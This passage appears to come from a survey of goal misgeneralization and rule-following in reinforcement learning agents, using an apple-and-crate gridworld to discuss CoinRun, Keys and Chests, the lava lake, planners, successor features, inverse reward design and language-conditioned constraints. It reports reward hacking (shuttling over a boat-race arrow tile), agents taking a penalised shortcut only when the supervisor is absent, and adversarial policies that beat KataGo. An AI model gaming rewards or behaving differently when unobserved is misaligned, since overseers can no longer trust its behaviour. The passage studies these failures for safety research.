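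Neither choice contradicts the training reward, which covered only yellow lines. Choosing the gem is a mistake only if the designer wanted lines. The result does show that an agent may respond to a new object as if it were an old one. The tiny colour-based policy did the same when it stepped onto purple crates because purple contains some red. If the crates in the apple world were red like the apples, an agent with a similar preference for colour might well seek them out and incur the -10 penalty each time. A network that relied more on shape would behave differently, and the penalty would not affect which of the two the designer got.

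### Keys, shields and trees

In the experiments described so far, the wrong goal fitted the training data perfectly or almost perfectly. Agents can also learn a wrong goal when their training data contain evidence against it.

In Keys and Chests, the agent earns a reward for each chest it opens but none for collecting keys, and each chest uses up a key. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was worth picking up. The test mazes had twice as many keys as chests. There, the agent collected all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless and the delay reduced its discounted return. Occasionally it spent the rest of an episode trying to reach the keys drawn in the inventory display at the top of the screen. Langosco and colleagues suggest that keys were easier to learn about because the agent came across them more often than it opened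 chests.

Shah and colleagues found a similar habit in a world much like the apple grid. Their Monster Gridworld has 14 × 14 cells and starts with five apples, five shields and five monsters that chase the agent. An apple gives +1 and a collision with a monster gives -1, but if the agent is carrying a shield, the collision destroys the monster and the shield without a penalty. The best policy is to collect shields while monsters remain and apples afterwards.

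One group of agents trained on 25-step episodes, during which monsters were almost always present. When tested on 200-step episodes, these agents often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting shields, so they ended up with more shields and fewer apples than agents trained on 200-step episodes. They still collected some apples, so their behaviour lay somewhere between the intended goal and a pure preference for shields. Agents trained on 100-step episodes, which included stretches without monsters, behaved almost exactly like those trained on 200-step episodes.

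The test environment differed from training only in the length of the episode. The agents created the new situation themselves by destroying monsters effectively. A designer who compared the starting grids in training and testing would have found no difference.

Tree Gridworld takes this further by removing the line between training and testing. The agent gets +1 for each tree it chops, and it learns continuously, with no resets. The grid holds up to ten trees. If n trees are left, a new one grows in a given step with probability

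$$r = \max\left(10^{-6},\; 0.3\,\frac{\log(1+n)}{\log 11}\right)$$

With five trees left this is about 0.22, with one tree about 0.09, and with none it is one in a million. A sensible agent therefore leaves some trees standing. At first the agent was too clumsy to do any damage, and every improvement in chopping brought more reward. Then it became good enough to cut down every tree, and its reward stayed near zero for a long time. Later it learned to chop only when seven or more trees remained.

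This agent did learn the missing lesson, because it kept training after the disaster and trees could still grow back. The experimenters ran 256 copies of the world at once. If all of them were bare, a tree would still appear in one of them about every 3,900 steps, giving the agent something to learn from. When Shah and colleagues set the minimum growth rate to zero, the agent still wiped out the trees and could never recover. An agent that keeps learning in use can therefore learn a rule the first time it applies, provided the agent can recover from what happens.

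### A visible penalty that changed nothing

The agent that followed the wrong partner round the coloured spheres is the most instructive case for an untested rule, because it involves actual penalties. Shah and colleagues did not design it to fail; another research group had built it to study learning from others. In training, the expert partner was present only some of the time and could disappear partway through an episode, so the agent learned to follow the expert and to remember the route after the expert had gone.

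Moving at random would usually score 0 or 1. With the wrong partner, which the experimenters called an "anti-expert", the agent did far worse than that, even though it could observe every penalty. A person in that position would soon stop following the partner and try a different order.

The penalty had no effect because reward affects such a system in two ways. During training, the update uses it to change the weights. The agent also receives it as a number in its input, next to the picture of the scene. At test the weights no longer change, so the penalty can affect the agent's moves only through that number, and only in ways that training has already set up.

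Whenever a partner was present in training, it was right, so an agent that followed it closely had little chance to see a negative reward while following. Penalties would mostly have come when the agent was exploring alone. The training data therefore never combined a visible partner with a string of penalties, and no update favoured leaving a partner in response to repeated penalties. Even if the network had learned to change course after a penalty when alone, it would not necessarily do the same with a partner present. The agent was also trained separately to predict the partner's position, which may have made the partner a stronger cue. Shah and colleagues did not test this explanation directly, but it follows from how the agent was trained.

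An apple agent could therefore receive -10 at its first crate, see that reward in its next observation, and still walk over the second crate. Seeing the reward would help only if training had included other occasions when a bad reward was a reason to change plans.

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) gives a simpler example. In one of its small test environments, an agent has to cross an island without touching the water. At every step the agent is told its distance from the nearest water cell, which it could use to stay safe while learning. The two algorithms tested, A2C and Rainbow, both learned to reach the goal but stepped into the water more than 100 times during training. Neither has a mechanism for handling such a constraint, so the distance information had no effect.

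### The lava lake

The same set includes an environment designed to test distribution shift. The agent has to go through a gap in a lava lake to reach a goal on the far side. It loses 1 point per step and gains 50 at the goal. The gap is always in the same place during training, but at test it is one cell higher or lower.

Leike and colleagues trained each algorithm for a million steps with 20 random seeds and discarded the worst quarter of the runs. On the shifted lava lake, Rainbow averaged -72.5 and A2C averaged -78.5. The best possible score is about +40, and an agent that stands still for all 100 steps gets -100. Some agents ran straight into the lava, and others bumped into the same wall until time ran out.

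The CoinRun agent stayed competent when its world changed, but the lava agents did not. Langosco and colleagues devised a formal test to distinguish these two outcomes and tried it on paths generated by scripts on a 20 × 20 grid. One script headed efficiently for the place where the goal used to be, and the test gave a probability of 0.9999 that an agent with a goal had produced the path. Another script moved at random unless it happened to cross a memorised route, and the probability for its path was 0.07. The lava agents' paths look more like those of the second script, though nobody has run the test on them.

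The agents would also have triggered the lava penalty many times, since lava was present throughout training and both algorithms explore partly at random. But they didn't need to look at where the lava was, because when every episode has the same layout, a fixed sequence of moves works as well as a policy that responds to the lava's position.

The agents could learn a conditional rule when training required one. In another environment, a supervisor is present in a random half of the episodes, and the agent can observe whether the supervisor is there. Stepping on a certain tile costs 30 points if the supervisor is present and nothing otherwise. A2C and Rainbow learned to take the short cut over the tile only when the supervisor was away, although the designers had hoped they would take the long way round every time.

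### Language models on the same grids

Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, converted these environments to text and gave them to four language models from 2025. Each model saw the grid as rows of characters and chose one move at a time, up to a limit of 50. The prompt identified the model's symbol and listed its possible moves. It did not mention the goal, the rewards or any danger, because the experimenters wanted to avoid hints and thought it wasn't feasible to list everything that counts as safe.

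| Model | Lava lake, average score | Island, average score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | -34.9 | 43.7 |
| GPT-5-mini | -34.1 | 46.0 |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | -54.7 | 45.2 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | -6.5 | 45.5 |
| Approximate maximum | 40 | 45 |

All four models did well on the island and badly at the lava lake. A typical success at the lake scored +40 and a typical failure -55. If every episode had ended with one of these scores, Qwen3-235B-Thinking would have succeeded about half the time and GPT-5-mini about one time in five. The spread of the scores fits this rough estimate.

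The environment is called Distributional Shift, but these models had never trained on the original lake, so the new layout was not a shift for them. They also made different mistakes from the 2017 agents. GPT-5-mini correctly identified the letter L as lava, and in one failed episode it set out to go round the lake but miscounted the columns, concluded that it was below the gap and moved up into the lava. It had learned to avoid lava, presumably from its training text, but lost track of its position. Newer models may count columns more reliably.

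Çağatan and Zhao also trained smaller models, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, on the rewards of four of the environments. Before training, all of them scored between -52 and -60 at the lava lake. During training, their scores in training and validation runs rose steadily together. This shows that language models can learn the task from its rewards. It is weaker evidence about how they would act in layouts missing from training because, as Leike and colleagues point out, an agent that trains on many versions of the lake no longer needs to generalise very far.

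During training on the island, the models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters learned to walk into the water, apparently mistaking it for the goal. Entering the water or the goal ends the episode, and each step subtracts 1 point. The training algorithm, GRPO, compares several attempts from the same start and reinforces those that score above their average. Suppose two attempts end in drowning and score -3 and -8, while two others run out of time after wandering and score -50 each. The average is about -28, so GRPO reinforces both drownings.

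If no attempt in a group reaches the goal, the +50 for reaching it never enters the calculation. Like the crate penalty, it is then correct reward code that has no influence on the policy. The 14-billion-parameter model learned to reach the goal with one random seed, scoring about +45, but did not do so reliably. Untrained larger models solve the island almost perfectly, so the task is not hard for a language model. The small models hadn't reached the goal often enough for its reward to affect what they learned.

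### Stating the goal in the prompt

Since the prompts left out the goal, a low score could mean a model didn't know what to do. Çağatan and Zhao checked this in Boat Race, where the agent should sail clockwise round a track. It gets 3 points each time it enters an arrow tile in the right direction and loses 1 point per step. An agent can earn as much by shuttling back and forth over one arrow tile as by sailing round the track, so the experimenters keep a hidden score that counts progress round the track.

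| Model and prompt | Hidden score (progress) | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct, no goal given | -9.1 | -19.9 |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct, told to complete laps | 22.0 | 6.8 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking, no goal given | 48.4 | 24.1 |

A single instruction raised Qwen3-235B-Instruct's hidden score by 31 points. The model still did less than half as well as Qwen3-235B-Thinking, which worked out from the grid alone that it should go round the track. Çağatan and Zhao conclude that the missing goal was not the main problem.

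They also describe the first row of the table as a clear exploit, but the reward in that row doesn't support this. Moving back and forth over an arrow tile for 50 steps earns about 25 × 3 - 50 = 25 points. A reward of -19.9 means the model entered arrow tiles in the right direction only about ten times. It seems to have been wandering, as one might expect of a player who hasn't been told the rules.

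The smaller models trained on the Boat Race rewards did learn to shuttle back and forth. Those with 7 and 14 billion parameters reached a reward of about 22 but a hidden score near 0. They had only the rewards to learn from and made almost no progress round the track, whereas the one model whose prompt stated the goal did make progress. The models differ in size and generation, so the comparison is loose, but it illustrates how a sentence in the prompt can supply information that the reward signal lacks.

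### When agents meet something new

Few of these experiments introduced a new kind of object. *NovGrid* (Balloch, Lin and colleagues, 2022) is a tool for doing so more systematically. It extends MiniGrid, a widely used family of grid worlds, and changes the world suddenly at an episode the experimenter chooses. Balloch, Lin and colleagues sort the changes by their effect on the best solution. A *barrier* makes it longer, a *shortcut* makes it shorter, and a *delta* leaves its length the same. They assume throughout that the agent's reward stays the same.

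A crate on the only short route to an apple would be a barrier in this scheme. It also fits the assumption, because the reward code already contains the -10. But most of the 11 examples supplied with NovGrid change the rules for familiar objects. For example, a blue key opens the door instead of a yellow one, or lava becomes harmless.

The harmless lava reverses the crate example, because an agent that has learned to avoid lava gets no chance to find out that it could now walk across. Balloch and colleagues make the same point about a door that no longer needs a key, since an agent that doesn't explore may keep fetching the key forever. Agents can miss a new shortcut in this way, but a new barrier affects an agent as soon as its old policy runs into it. NovGrid is meant for agents that keep learning after the change, so an agent that hit a crate could begin to learn from the penalty, which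 an agent with frozen weights could not do.

In all the experiments, how an agent treated an object depended on what had guided it in training. Agents that had steered by location or direction ignored the object, as with the displaced coin and cheese. Those that had steered by appearance or another familiar feature treated a new object as a known one, as with the yellow gem. Language models can also treat a new symbol as a familiar one. In an environment where a tile marked "I" may shut the agent down, Qwen3-235B-Thinking took the tile for an item to collect and walked onto it. When the tile disappeared from view, it concluded that it had picked the item up. It got a high safety score for not avoiding the shutdown, but only because it had misread the tile.

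None of the agents with fixed weights explored the new thing to find out what it was. The closest case was a model still in training, which Çağatan and Zhao encouraged to explore through its prompt. It explored more at first, but once it found the shortcut over the penalised tile in the supervisor environment, it settled on the same unsafe route as the others.

### How close these cases are to the purple crate

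As with the crate, two reward functions in CoinRun, "10 for the coin" and "10 for the end of the level", give the same rewards for everything that happens in training and differ only once the agent is in use. The proof that identical rewards give identical runs therefore applies to CoinRun too.

In CoinRun, the agent received the coin's reward at the end of every successful training episode. It learned a proxy that tracked the reward, but a network with a different inductive bias could have learned to fetch the coin from the same data. The apple agent follows the true goal without the rule about crates, because nothing in its training could have taught it about the -10 penalty. It would avoid crates only if it were generally wary of unfamiliar objects or if crates happened to resemble walls, neither of which would result from the penalty.

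The proof doesn't apply to Keys and Chests or Monster Gridworld, because their training data did distinguish the right goal from the wrong one. The agents picked up many keys and shields in training and never got a reward for doing so. They went wrong because a habit that was slightly off reduced their reward only a little in training.

The anti-expert experiment shows that a rule can come up in one setting and have no effect in another. Its agent had most likely met penalties in training, but hardly ever while it was following a partner. Shah and colleagues also discuss a possible case in a deployed language model. InstructGPT, which OpenAI had fine-tuned to be helpful, truthful and harmless, gave detailed advice on how to steal from a grocery store. Shah and colleagues speculate that few of its fine-tuning examples were harmful requests, in which case the harmlessness rule would hardly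 ever have come up. But the people who rated its answers were told to put helpfulness first, so they may have rewarded answers like this one. Without the ratings, nobody can tell whether the rule never came up in training or whether training rewarded answers that broke it.

None of these experiments put a penalty on an object and then kept the object out of training. The figures of 89% and 114 out of 114 therefore don't measure how often an apple agent would hit a crate. Shah and colleagues add that they and others built many of the examples to produce the failure, so the examples show little about how common it is. A direct test would take little compute. It would train one group of agents with the crate penalty and another without it, on the same crate-free grids, and then count how often each group hits crates. The proof predicts equal counts, up to chance, and the gem result suggests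 that both would change with the colour of the crate.

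## Which agents can follow a rule they were never penalised for breaking?

An agent can avoid the first crate it meets if it applies the written rule, or something close to it, when choosing a move. The agents in the maze and platform games could not do this because the reward code played no part in choosing their moves after training.

Four other designs use the rule when choosing actions. A planner runs the reward code on predicted outcomes. An agent with successor features stores the penalty as a separate number that the designer can change. Inverse reward design treats the written reward as evidence of what the designer wants. Some policies take the rule as a sentence in their input. Each design can handle some rules that the agent was never penalised for breaking. Crates are a harder test because they never appeared in training.

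### Planning with the reward code

Suppose the agent is back at the fork where a short and a long path lead to the same apple. The short path takes three steps and has a crate on the second. The long path takes six. Each step of delay multiplies a reward by 0.95.

A simple planner turns the picture into a map of labelled cells. It then uses a model of the game to predict where each sequence of moves would lead, and runs the reward function on every predicted step. On the short path, the second predicted step enters a crate cell, so the branch with the -10 runs. The totals are

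$$\text{short: } 0.95 \times (-10) + 0.95^2 \times 1 \approx -8.60 \qquad \text{long: } 0.95^5 \times 1 \approx 0.77$$

and the planner goes the long way round. If the map reader, the model and the reward function are all hand-written programs, the agent needs no training, so it doesn't matter that crates were never part of it. The size of the penalty also matters here, which it did not for the trained policies. With a penalty of 0.1 instead of 10, the short path would be worth 0.81 and the planner would walk over the crate.

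In more complex worlds, planners often have to learn some of these parts, and any learned part can cause the planner to break the rule. A map reader trained on floors, walls and apples has only those three labels. If it labels the crate as floor, the reward function correctly returns 0 for floor and the planner walks over the crate. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe the same fault in Lavaland, where a terrain classifier that was never trained on lava gives it a meaningless label, which makes the reward arbitrary.

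The model of the game can also be wrong about what happens when the agent touches a crate. After training on crate-free grids, it might predict that a crate's purple cell stops the agent as a wall does. The planner would then usually go round crates, but it would assign no penalty to bumping into one. Jeen (2025) warns in *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* that simulators learned from data are only approximately correct and can be "pathologically incorrect" outside their training distribution.

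A planner that also learns its reward model from experience has no access to the -10. If the model scores cells by colour, as the small colour-based policy did, it may value a purple crate at half an apple because purple is half red. The planner would then take detours to collect crates, and searching deeper would only help it find more.

### When the search stops too early

Even with the true reward code, a planner can rarely search to the end of an episode. With four moves per step, ten steps allow about a million sequences. Many planners therefore search a limited number of steps and then add a learned value estimate for the position they reach. If a planner learned that estimate on grids without crates, it applies the rule only to the steps within the search.

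In the apple world, even a one-step search keeps the agent off crates, because the reward code runs on the step that would enter one. But the agent may still fail to reach its apple. Suppose it is in a corridor, facing a crate with the last apple just behind it, and the way round takes ten moves. Its value estimate depends only on the distance to the apple, measured straight through any crate. If the agent steps back, stepping forward again raises the estimate, so the agent hovers in front of the crate until time runs out. To choose the way round, it has to search at least nine moves ahead, far enough to reach a cell next to the apple.

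A short search is more dangerous when the agent can't undo its moves. If the floor were icy and the agent slid six cells once it set off, a planner that searched four steps ahead could start sliding towards a crate on the sixth cell and not detect it until it was too late to stop.

The board game Go has this property, since players can't take back a move. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained programs to beat KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo's network proposes moves and estimates the chance of winning, and a tree search uses both outputs. Each *visit* in the search examines one more position. If the game has ended at that position, the search uses the actual result from the game's scoring code. Otherwise it uses the network's estimate.

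A game of Go ends when both players pass in a row. The attacking program secured one corner and left stray stones in the large area that KataGo controlled. KataGo then passed as if it had already won. The attacker passed too and won under the scoring code, because its corner counted as territory while its stray stones stopped KataGo from scoring the large area. The attacker played Go badly enough to lose to human amateurs.

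The bad result was only two moves away, KataGo's pass and the attacker's pass, so even a small search should have found it. The attacker did win less often as KataGo searched more. When KataGo played without search, the attacker won all 160 games in one test. At 8 visits per move, the attacker won 15.3% of games if it assumed that KataGo was not searching, and 87.8% if it simulated KataGo's search. At 16 visits, even the attacker that simulated the search won only 8%, and at 32 or more it could no longer exploit KataGo.

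These figures measure the size of the search, not its depth. The program may spend eight visits on several different moves and never examine the two passes in a row. The attacker had also trained only against a KataGo that did not search, so some of the decline may come from its lack of practice against one that did.

KataGo needed the search because its network misjudged who was winning. In 247 of 250 further games without search, it passed and lost. After its final move in each game, it estimated its chance of winning at above 99.5%, and on average it predicted a win by 134.5 points when it was one move away from losing by 86. The attacker's network, which had trained on games like these, predicted the results almost exactly, so a network can learn to judge such positions. Wang and colleagues conjecture that the positions were very different from those in KataGo's self-play training.

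Some people suspected that KataGo was following human conventions. Human players usually agree at the end which stones are dead and remove them before counting, so a person in KataGo's position might well have passed. Wang and colleagues reply that they had switched off KataGo's optional features for human-style play. They scored the games automatically under a version of the Tromp-Taylor rules. KataGo had trained on that version and was set to use it.

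Even with the program's settings accounted for, the network could still have picked up the habit from games under other rules. KataGo trained on a random mix of rule sets. Its author estimated that the rule set in question made up a few per cent of the data, or 10 to 20% ignoring differences that should not matter here. But the network receives the current rules as part of its input, so if it did carry over a habit from other rules, it failed to act on a rule it had been given.

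Some scoring rule decided every game KataGo trained on, whereas the crate penalty was never triggered in training. KataGo apparently lacked experience of positions like these. The case is therefore evidence about the limits of search, which a second attack shows more clearly.

Wang and colleagues added a hard-coded ban on premature passes to KataGo, and the original attacker lost all 1,600 games against it. They then trained a new attacker against the modified program. It learned to lure KataGo into forming a ring of stones and then capture the whole ring. This attack won 95.7% of games against the modified KataGo at 4,096 visits per move, and 72% against the original at 10 million visits, far more than KataGo needs to outplay the best humans.

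More search helped in many positions. With 500,000 visits, KataGo found a winning move in eight of ten positions that it had lost at 1,600 visits. But when KataGo searched more, the attacker's captures came longer after KataGo's last chance to save the game. The average gap was 8.4 moves when KataGo searched 10 million positions, compared with 6.4 in games with less search. Wang and colleagues also let KataGo search a billion visits in five positions from games it had lost at a million, and it still chose a losing move in all five.

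An ordinary grid would be easier for an agent than this opponent, because crates don't move to exploit the agent's blind spots. But a designer who relies on search still has to know how far ahead an irreversible mistake can occur.

### A new penalty on a familiar object

*Successor features* make it possible to change a reward without searching ahead or retraining the agent. Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016), in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, write the expected reward for a step as

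$$r(s,a,s') = \phi(s,a,s')^{\top} w$$

where φ is a list of numbers that describe the step, its features, and w is a list of weights. The reward is the sum of each feature times its weight. In the apple world, the features could be "enters an apple cell" and "enters a crate cell", each equal to 1 or 0, with weights +1 and -10.

The agent learns how much of each feature it can expect to collect if it takes action a in state s and then follows policy π, with later steps counting less. These expected totals are the successor features, $\psi^{\pi}(s,a)$. Multiplying them by the weights gives the value of the action:

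$$Q^{\pi}(s,a) = \psi^{\pi}(s,a)^{\top} w$$

A policy's successor features depend on how the world works, not on the weights. So when the designer changes a weight, the agent can compute the new values of its old policies with one multiplication. Barreto and colleagues compare this to a producer whose production line stays the same while the prices of its goods change.

Suppose the training grids also contained mushrooms, which were worth nothing. The agent often walked over them, so it learned to predict when it would step on one. A mushroom now lies on the second step of the short path at the fork. After training, the designer decides mushrooms are fragile and changes their weight from 0 to -10.

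| Object on the short path | Its weight | Predicted contact on the short path | Value of the short path | Value of the long path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 0 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.77 |
| Mushroom | -10 | 0.95 | -8.60 | 0.77 |
| Crate | -10 | 0 | 0.90 | 0.77 |

With the new weight, the agent immediately switches to the long path, although it has never lost a point for stepping on a mushroom. With a crate in the same place, it keeps to the short path, because its predicted contact with crates is zero. The learning rule shows why:

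$$\psi^{\pi}(s,a) = \phi_{t+1} + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}^{\pi}\left[\psi^{\pi}(S_{t+1},\pi(S_{t+1}))\right]$$

The crate feature was 0 on every training step. If the agent keeps its predictions in a table that starts at zero, the crate entry stays at zero. A neural network would learn to output values near zero for crates on the training grids. It might output anything on its first picture of a crate, though most likely a value near zero. The -10 does enter the calculation, unlike with a policy gradient agent, but the agent multiplies it by a predicted contact count of about zero, so even a penalty of -1,000 would make no difference.

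Even for mushrooms, the method needs some further conditions. The table assumes that the agent already has a policy for each path. Barreto and colleagues store the successor features of several policies, and at each step the agent takes the action with the highest value under any of them. They prove that the combined policy is never worse than the best stored one by more than

$$\frac{2\epsilon}{1-\gamma}$$

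where ε is the largest error in the value estimates and γ is the discount. With γ = 0.95 the possible loss is 40ε. A weight of -10 multiplies any error in the predicted contact with mushrooms by ten, so an error of just 0.01 gives ε = 0.1 and a possible loss of 4, as much as four apples are worth. This is a worst case, but it shows how a large new penalty magnifies small errors in prediction. And if every stored policy tramples mushrooms, the theorem doesn't guarantee that the combined one will avoid them.

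The choice of features also matters. Barreto and colleagues note that any reward function fits their formula, because the reward itself can serve as a feature. But if the designer uses the whole apple-and-crate reward as one feature, there is no separate mushroom weight to change. Features learned by a network may leave out whatever didn't matter for the old task. *Advantages and Limitations of using Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (2017) found that reusing successor features on tasks with new rewards sped up learning considerably, but concluded that transferable features must not depend on the optimal policy for the old task.

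Finally, someone has to supply the new weight. Barreto and colleagues let their agent learn the weights from rewards when it faces a new task. Such an agent would have to step on a mushroom to discover that the weight had changed, so the agent has the advantage at the fork only if the designer sets the weight to -10 directly.

### Treating the written reward as evidence

A planner that takes the written reward literally can't make up for a rule the designer forgot, such as a penalty for lava in Lavaland. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed *inverse reward design* for this problem. The agent treats the written reward as evidence of what the designer wants, given the world the designer had in mind when writing it.

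Let $\tilde w$ be the weights the designer wrote and w the weights that express what the designer really wants. The method assumes that designers tend to write rewards that lead to good behaviour in the training world $\tilde M$. By Bayes' rule, the probability of w after seeing the written reward, called the posterior, is

$$P(w \mid \tilde w, \tilde M) \propto \frac{\exp\left(\beta\, w^{\top}\tilde\phi(\tilde w)\right)}{\tilde Z(w)}\,P(w), \qquad \tilde Z(w) = \int \exp\left(\beta\, w^{\top}\tilde\phi(w')\right)dw'$$

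Here $\tilde\phi(\tilde w)$ lists the features that an agent optimising the written reward would collect on average in the training world, and β measures how good the designer is at choosing rewards. P(w) is the prior, the agent's belief before it sees the written reward. The term $\tilde Z(w)$ covers all the other rewards w′ that the designer could have written, and corrects for true goals under which almost any written reward would have led to good results.

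Suppose the training world contains no lava, and split the true weights into a lava weight ℓ and a list v of all the others. No path through the training world touches lava, so the lava entry of $\tilde\phi$ is 0 for every reward the designer could have written. The product $w^{\top}\tilde\phi$ then depends only on v. The lava weight drops out of both the numerator and $\tilde Z$, which leaves

$$P(v,\ell \mid \tilde w,\tilde M) \propto f(v)\,P(v,\ell)$$

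for some function f that doesn't involve ℓ. If the prior treats the lava weight as independent of the other weights, the posterior for ℓ is exactly the prior. (If the prior links them, for example because people who dislike grass also tend to dislike lava, learning about v can shift ℓ indirectly.)

The result is the same whatever the designer wrote about lava, because changing the lava weight in the written reward does not change behaviour in a lava-free world. This is the invariance argument applied to the agent's inference about its designer. Inverse reward design therefore ignores even a rule that the designer did write. In the apple world, the agent would conclude nothing from a penalty of -10 for crates, just as if the weight were +10 or missing.

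The method avoids lava anyway because of how it plans. Suppose the agent's prior gives equal weight to crate scores of -10, 0 and +10. If it maximised its expected reward, it would use the average crate score, 0, and take the short path over the crate. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead use *risk-averse* planning, in which the agent picks the path with the best result under the least favourable score it considers possible. The short path is then worth -8.60 and the long path still 0.77, so the agent goes round. It would also go round a harmless rug, or a treasure worth ten apples, if it had never met one in training. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concede this and give a giant pot of gold as an example.

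The Lavaland experiments tested this on small maps. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass. The test maps were 5% lava, with dirt and grass in about the same proportion as before. The experimenters counted how often the agent's path touched lava. When the agent had a separate feature for lava, the version using inverse reward design with risk-averse planning reliably avoided lava, while the literal planner often went through it.

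In a harder version, each type of terrain produced 50 noisy measurements, and nothing in the agent's input labelled lava. The agent still avoided lava almost as well when the designer's reward was a weighted sum of these measurements. All the methods did much worse when a classifier first sorted every cell into dirt, grass or target, because the classifier was likely to mistake at least one lava cell for a target. Inverse reward design therefore also depends on recognising that an object is new. A planner with the true penalty has a harder recognition task, because it has to identify a crate as a crate.

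Worst-case planning also needs a reference point, because rewards are meaningful only relative to each other. If the planner fixes the value of the starting position at zero, the agent tends to stay where it is whenever it is very unsure. Comparing each path with the features typical of training worked better in Lavaland, probably because most test maps still offered a path much like those in training. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect the best reference point to depend on the situation.

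An agent that distrusts untested weights has an advantage when the designer has forgotten a hazard like lava, but it also ignores useful information in the rule about crates. A designer who adds a line about crates has probably thought about them, but the method assumes that designers choose a reward only for the behaviour it produces in training. A better model of how people write rewards could treat an untested line as some evidence of what the designer wants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggest using the agent's uncertainty to ask the designer follow-up questions, and in the apple world one question about crates would be enough.

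### Rules written as sentences

People can also train a policy to obey many rules, each given to it as text. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Natural Language Constraints* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2020) introduced a benchmark for this called HazardWorld. In its grid version, an agent on a 13 × 13 grid sees the 7 × 7 cells around it and collects a ball, a box and a key. The grid also contains lava, water and grass, and at the start of each episode the agent receives a sentence that restricts one or more of them.

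The sentences express three kinds of constraint. Some limit how often the agent may enter a type of cell, such as at most five times for lava. Others require the agent to keep a minimum distance, such as more than two steps from water. The rest depend on earlier events, such as a ban on entering water once the agent has walked on grass. Paid workers wrote 984 sentences for the grid version, and Yang and colleagues used 787 for training and 197 for testing.

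The POLCO agent has two networks. An *interpreter* reads the sentence and the visible cells, then produces a mask that marks the forbidden cells and an estimate of how many violations the sentence allows. A policy network then chooses moves based on the cells, the mask and the number of violations so far. The interpreter learned from examples of violations on the paths of an agent that moved at random.

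At test time, the maps and sentences were new, and the key was worth -3 instead of +3. The agent adapted to the new rewards without being penalised for violations. In every grid condition, POLCO exceeded its violation limits less than the comparison agents did and earned more reward. In a separate test that supplied the correct masks, removing them raised excess violations by about two thirds. A simpler agent that fed the sentence and the picture into one network broke more constraints and in most cases earned little reward.

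This is good evidence that an agent can learn to understand new wordings, but not that it can follow new rules, because Yang and colleagues drew the test constraints from the same set as the training constraints. "Keep off the lava" might be a new sentence, but the agent had already trained with a ban on lava. The test that came closest to a new rule required the agent to obey several constraints at once after training with one at a time. Adding the masks together worked better than the alternatives, though each constraint was still of a familiar kind. A new rule, such as one about purple crates, would require the interpreter to mark a kind of cell it had never marked, based on a word it had never linked to a cell.

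In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Free-form Natural Language Constraints and Pre-Trained Language Models*, Lou, Zhang and colleagues (2024) replaced the interpreter with language models already trained on large amounts of text. GPT-3.5 condenses the constraint. A program describes each step of the agent's behaviour in words, and a smaller language model turns both texts into lists of numbers that reflect their meaning. If the two lists are similar enough, the system counts the step as a violation. The policy then trains on these predicted violations, so nobody has to write a penalty function for each rule.

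In one test by Lou and colleagues, lava filled the grid except for a single winding path. The agent violated its constraints an average of 3.2 times per episode, and 6.8 times without the shortening step. On another layout, extra training on pairs of constraints raised the share of violations that the detector caught from 86.6% to 98.0%. Lou and colleagues used 20 constraints for each task and don't describe a test on constraints kept out of training.

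Their detector could probably recognise when an agent breaks the crate rule, even without any examples. If the describing program has a phrase for crates, it could produce "the agent stepped onto a purple crate". That is close in meaning to "keep off purple crates", and the language models learned those words elsewhere. But the policy learns from the detector's output, and on crate-free grids the detector would have no crate violation to report, so the policy would have to generalise from sentences about other hazards. A planner could make better use of the detector by describing its predicted steps in words and checking them before it moved.

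*Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026), a newer paper, does test objects that were missing from training. It describes a safety filter for robots, a kind of shield, that takes its constraint as a sentence. The filter was trained on one set of constraints and tested on scenes with two new objects. In a block-stacking task, two blocks were changed to yellow and purple, colours the filter had not seen in training. In another test, cylinders in new colours replaced the cubes. The results suggest that the filter can generalise to constraints it never trained on.

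This is much closer to the purple crate case than HazardWorld is, but the objects were new only to the filter. The filter uses the internal representation of a larger vision-language model, which was probably trained on similar objects. The rules also seem to have been much the same in kind, with only the colours and shapes changed. And the filter had been trained on other constraints, whereas the apple agent has never been penalised for anything.

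*ASPECT* (2026) tested new goals rather than new prohibitions. In one 3D environment, an agent that had learned to find a blue box had to find a yellow toy duck. An ordinary policy scored 2.8, while a method that uses language to relate the new task to the old one scored 8.4 without practising on the duck. A policy fully retrained on the duck scored 10. This transfer works because finding a duck is much like finding a box. To transfer a prohibition in the same way, the agent would need a familiar hazard to compare the crate with. The closest thing in the apple world is a wall, which blocks the agent, but there is no penalty for touching it.

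## Why do language models state a rule and then break it?

A language model can learn a rule such as "avoid purple crates" from one sentence in its prompt, without first receiving a penalty. Words like "crate" and "avoid" have probably appeared many times in its training text. Yet a model that can repeat the rule may still walk onto the crate. The *knowing-doing gap* is the difference between how often a model states the right rule or fact and how often it acts accordingly.

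Suppose the prompt forbids stepping on purple crates, and a purple crate is on the shortest path to an apple. Five things have to go right for the model to avoid the crate.

| Step | In the apple world |
|---|---|
| Parse the rule | The model works out that it must not enter a cell with a purple crate |
| Notice that it applies | It recognises a crate in the cell to its right |
| Infer the required action | It concludes that it should go up instead |
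| Choose that action over the habitual one | It gives up the short path it would normally take |
| Carry it out | It outputs "up" |

The move onto the crate looks the same whichever step failed, but the fix depends on which step it was. Clearer wording can correct a parsing error, for example, but it won't help if the model parsed the rule correctly and took the short path anyway. Several studies from 2026 therefore measure models' knowledge separately from their behavior.

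### Noticing that something is wrong

*STOCKTAKE* (Deb and Krishnan, 2026) puts four language models in charge of ordering stock for a simulated electronics importer over 26 weeks. Hidden problems such as port congestion or a failing supplier raise costs, and the model sees only symptoms, such as longer waits for a berth. Each week it places an order and writes down its reasons. A second model then checks whether those reasons mention the problems actually occurring.

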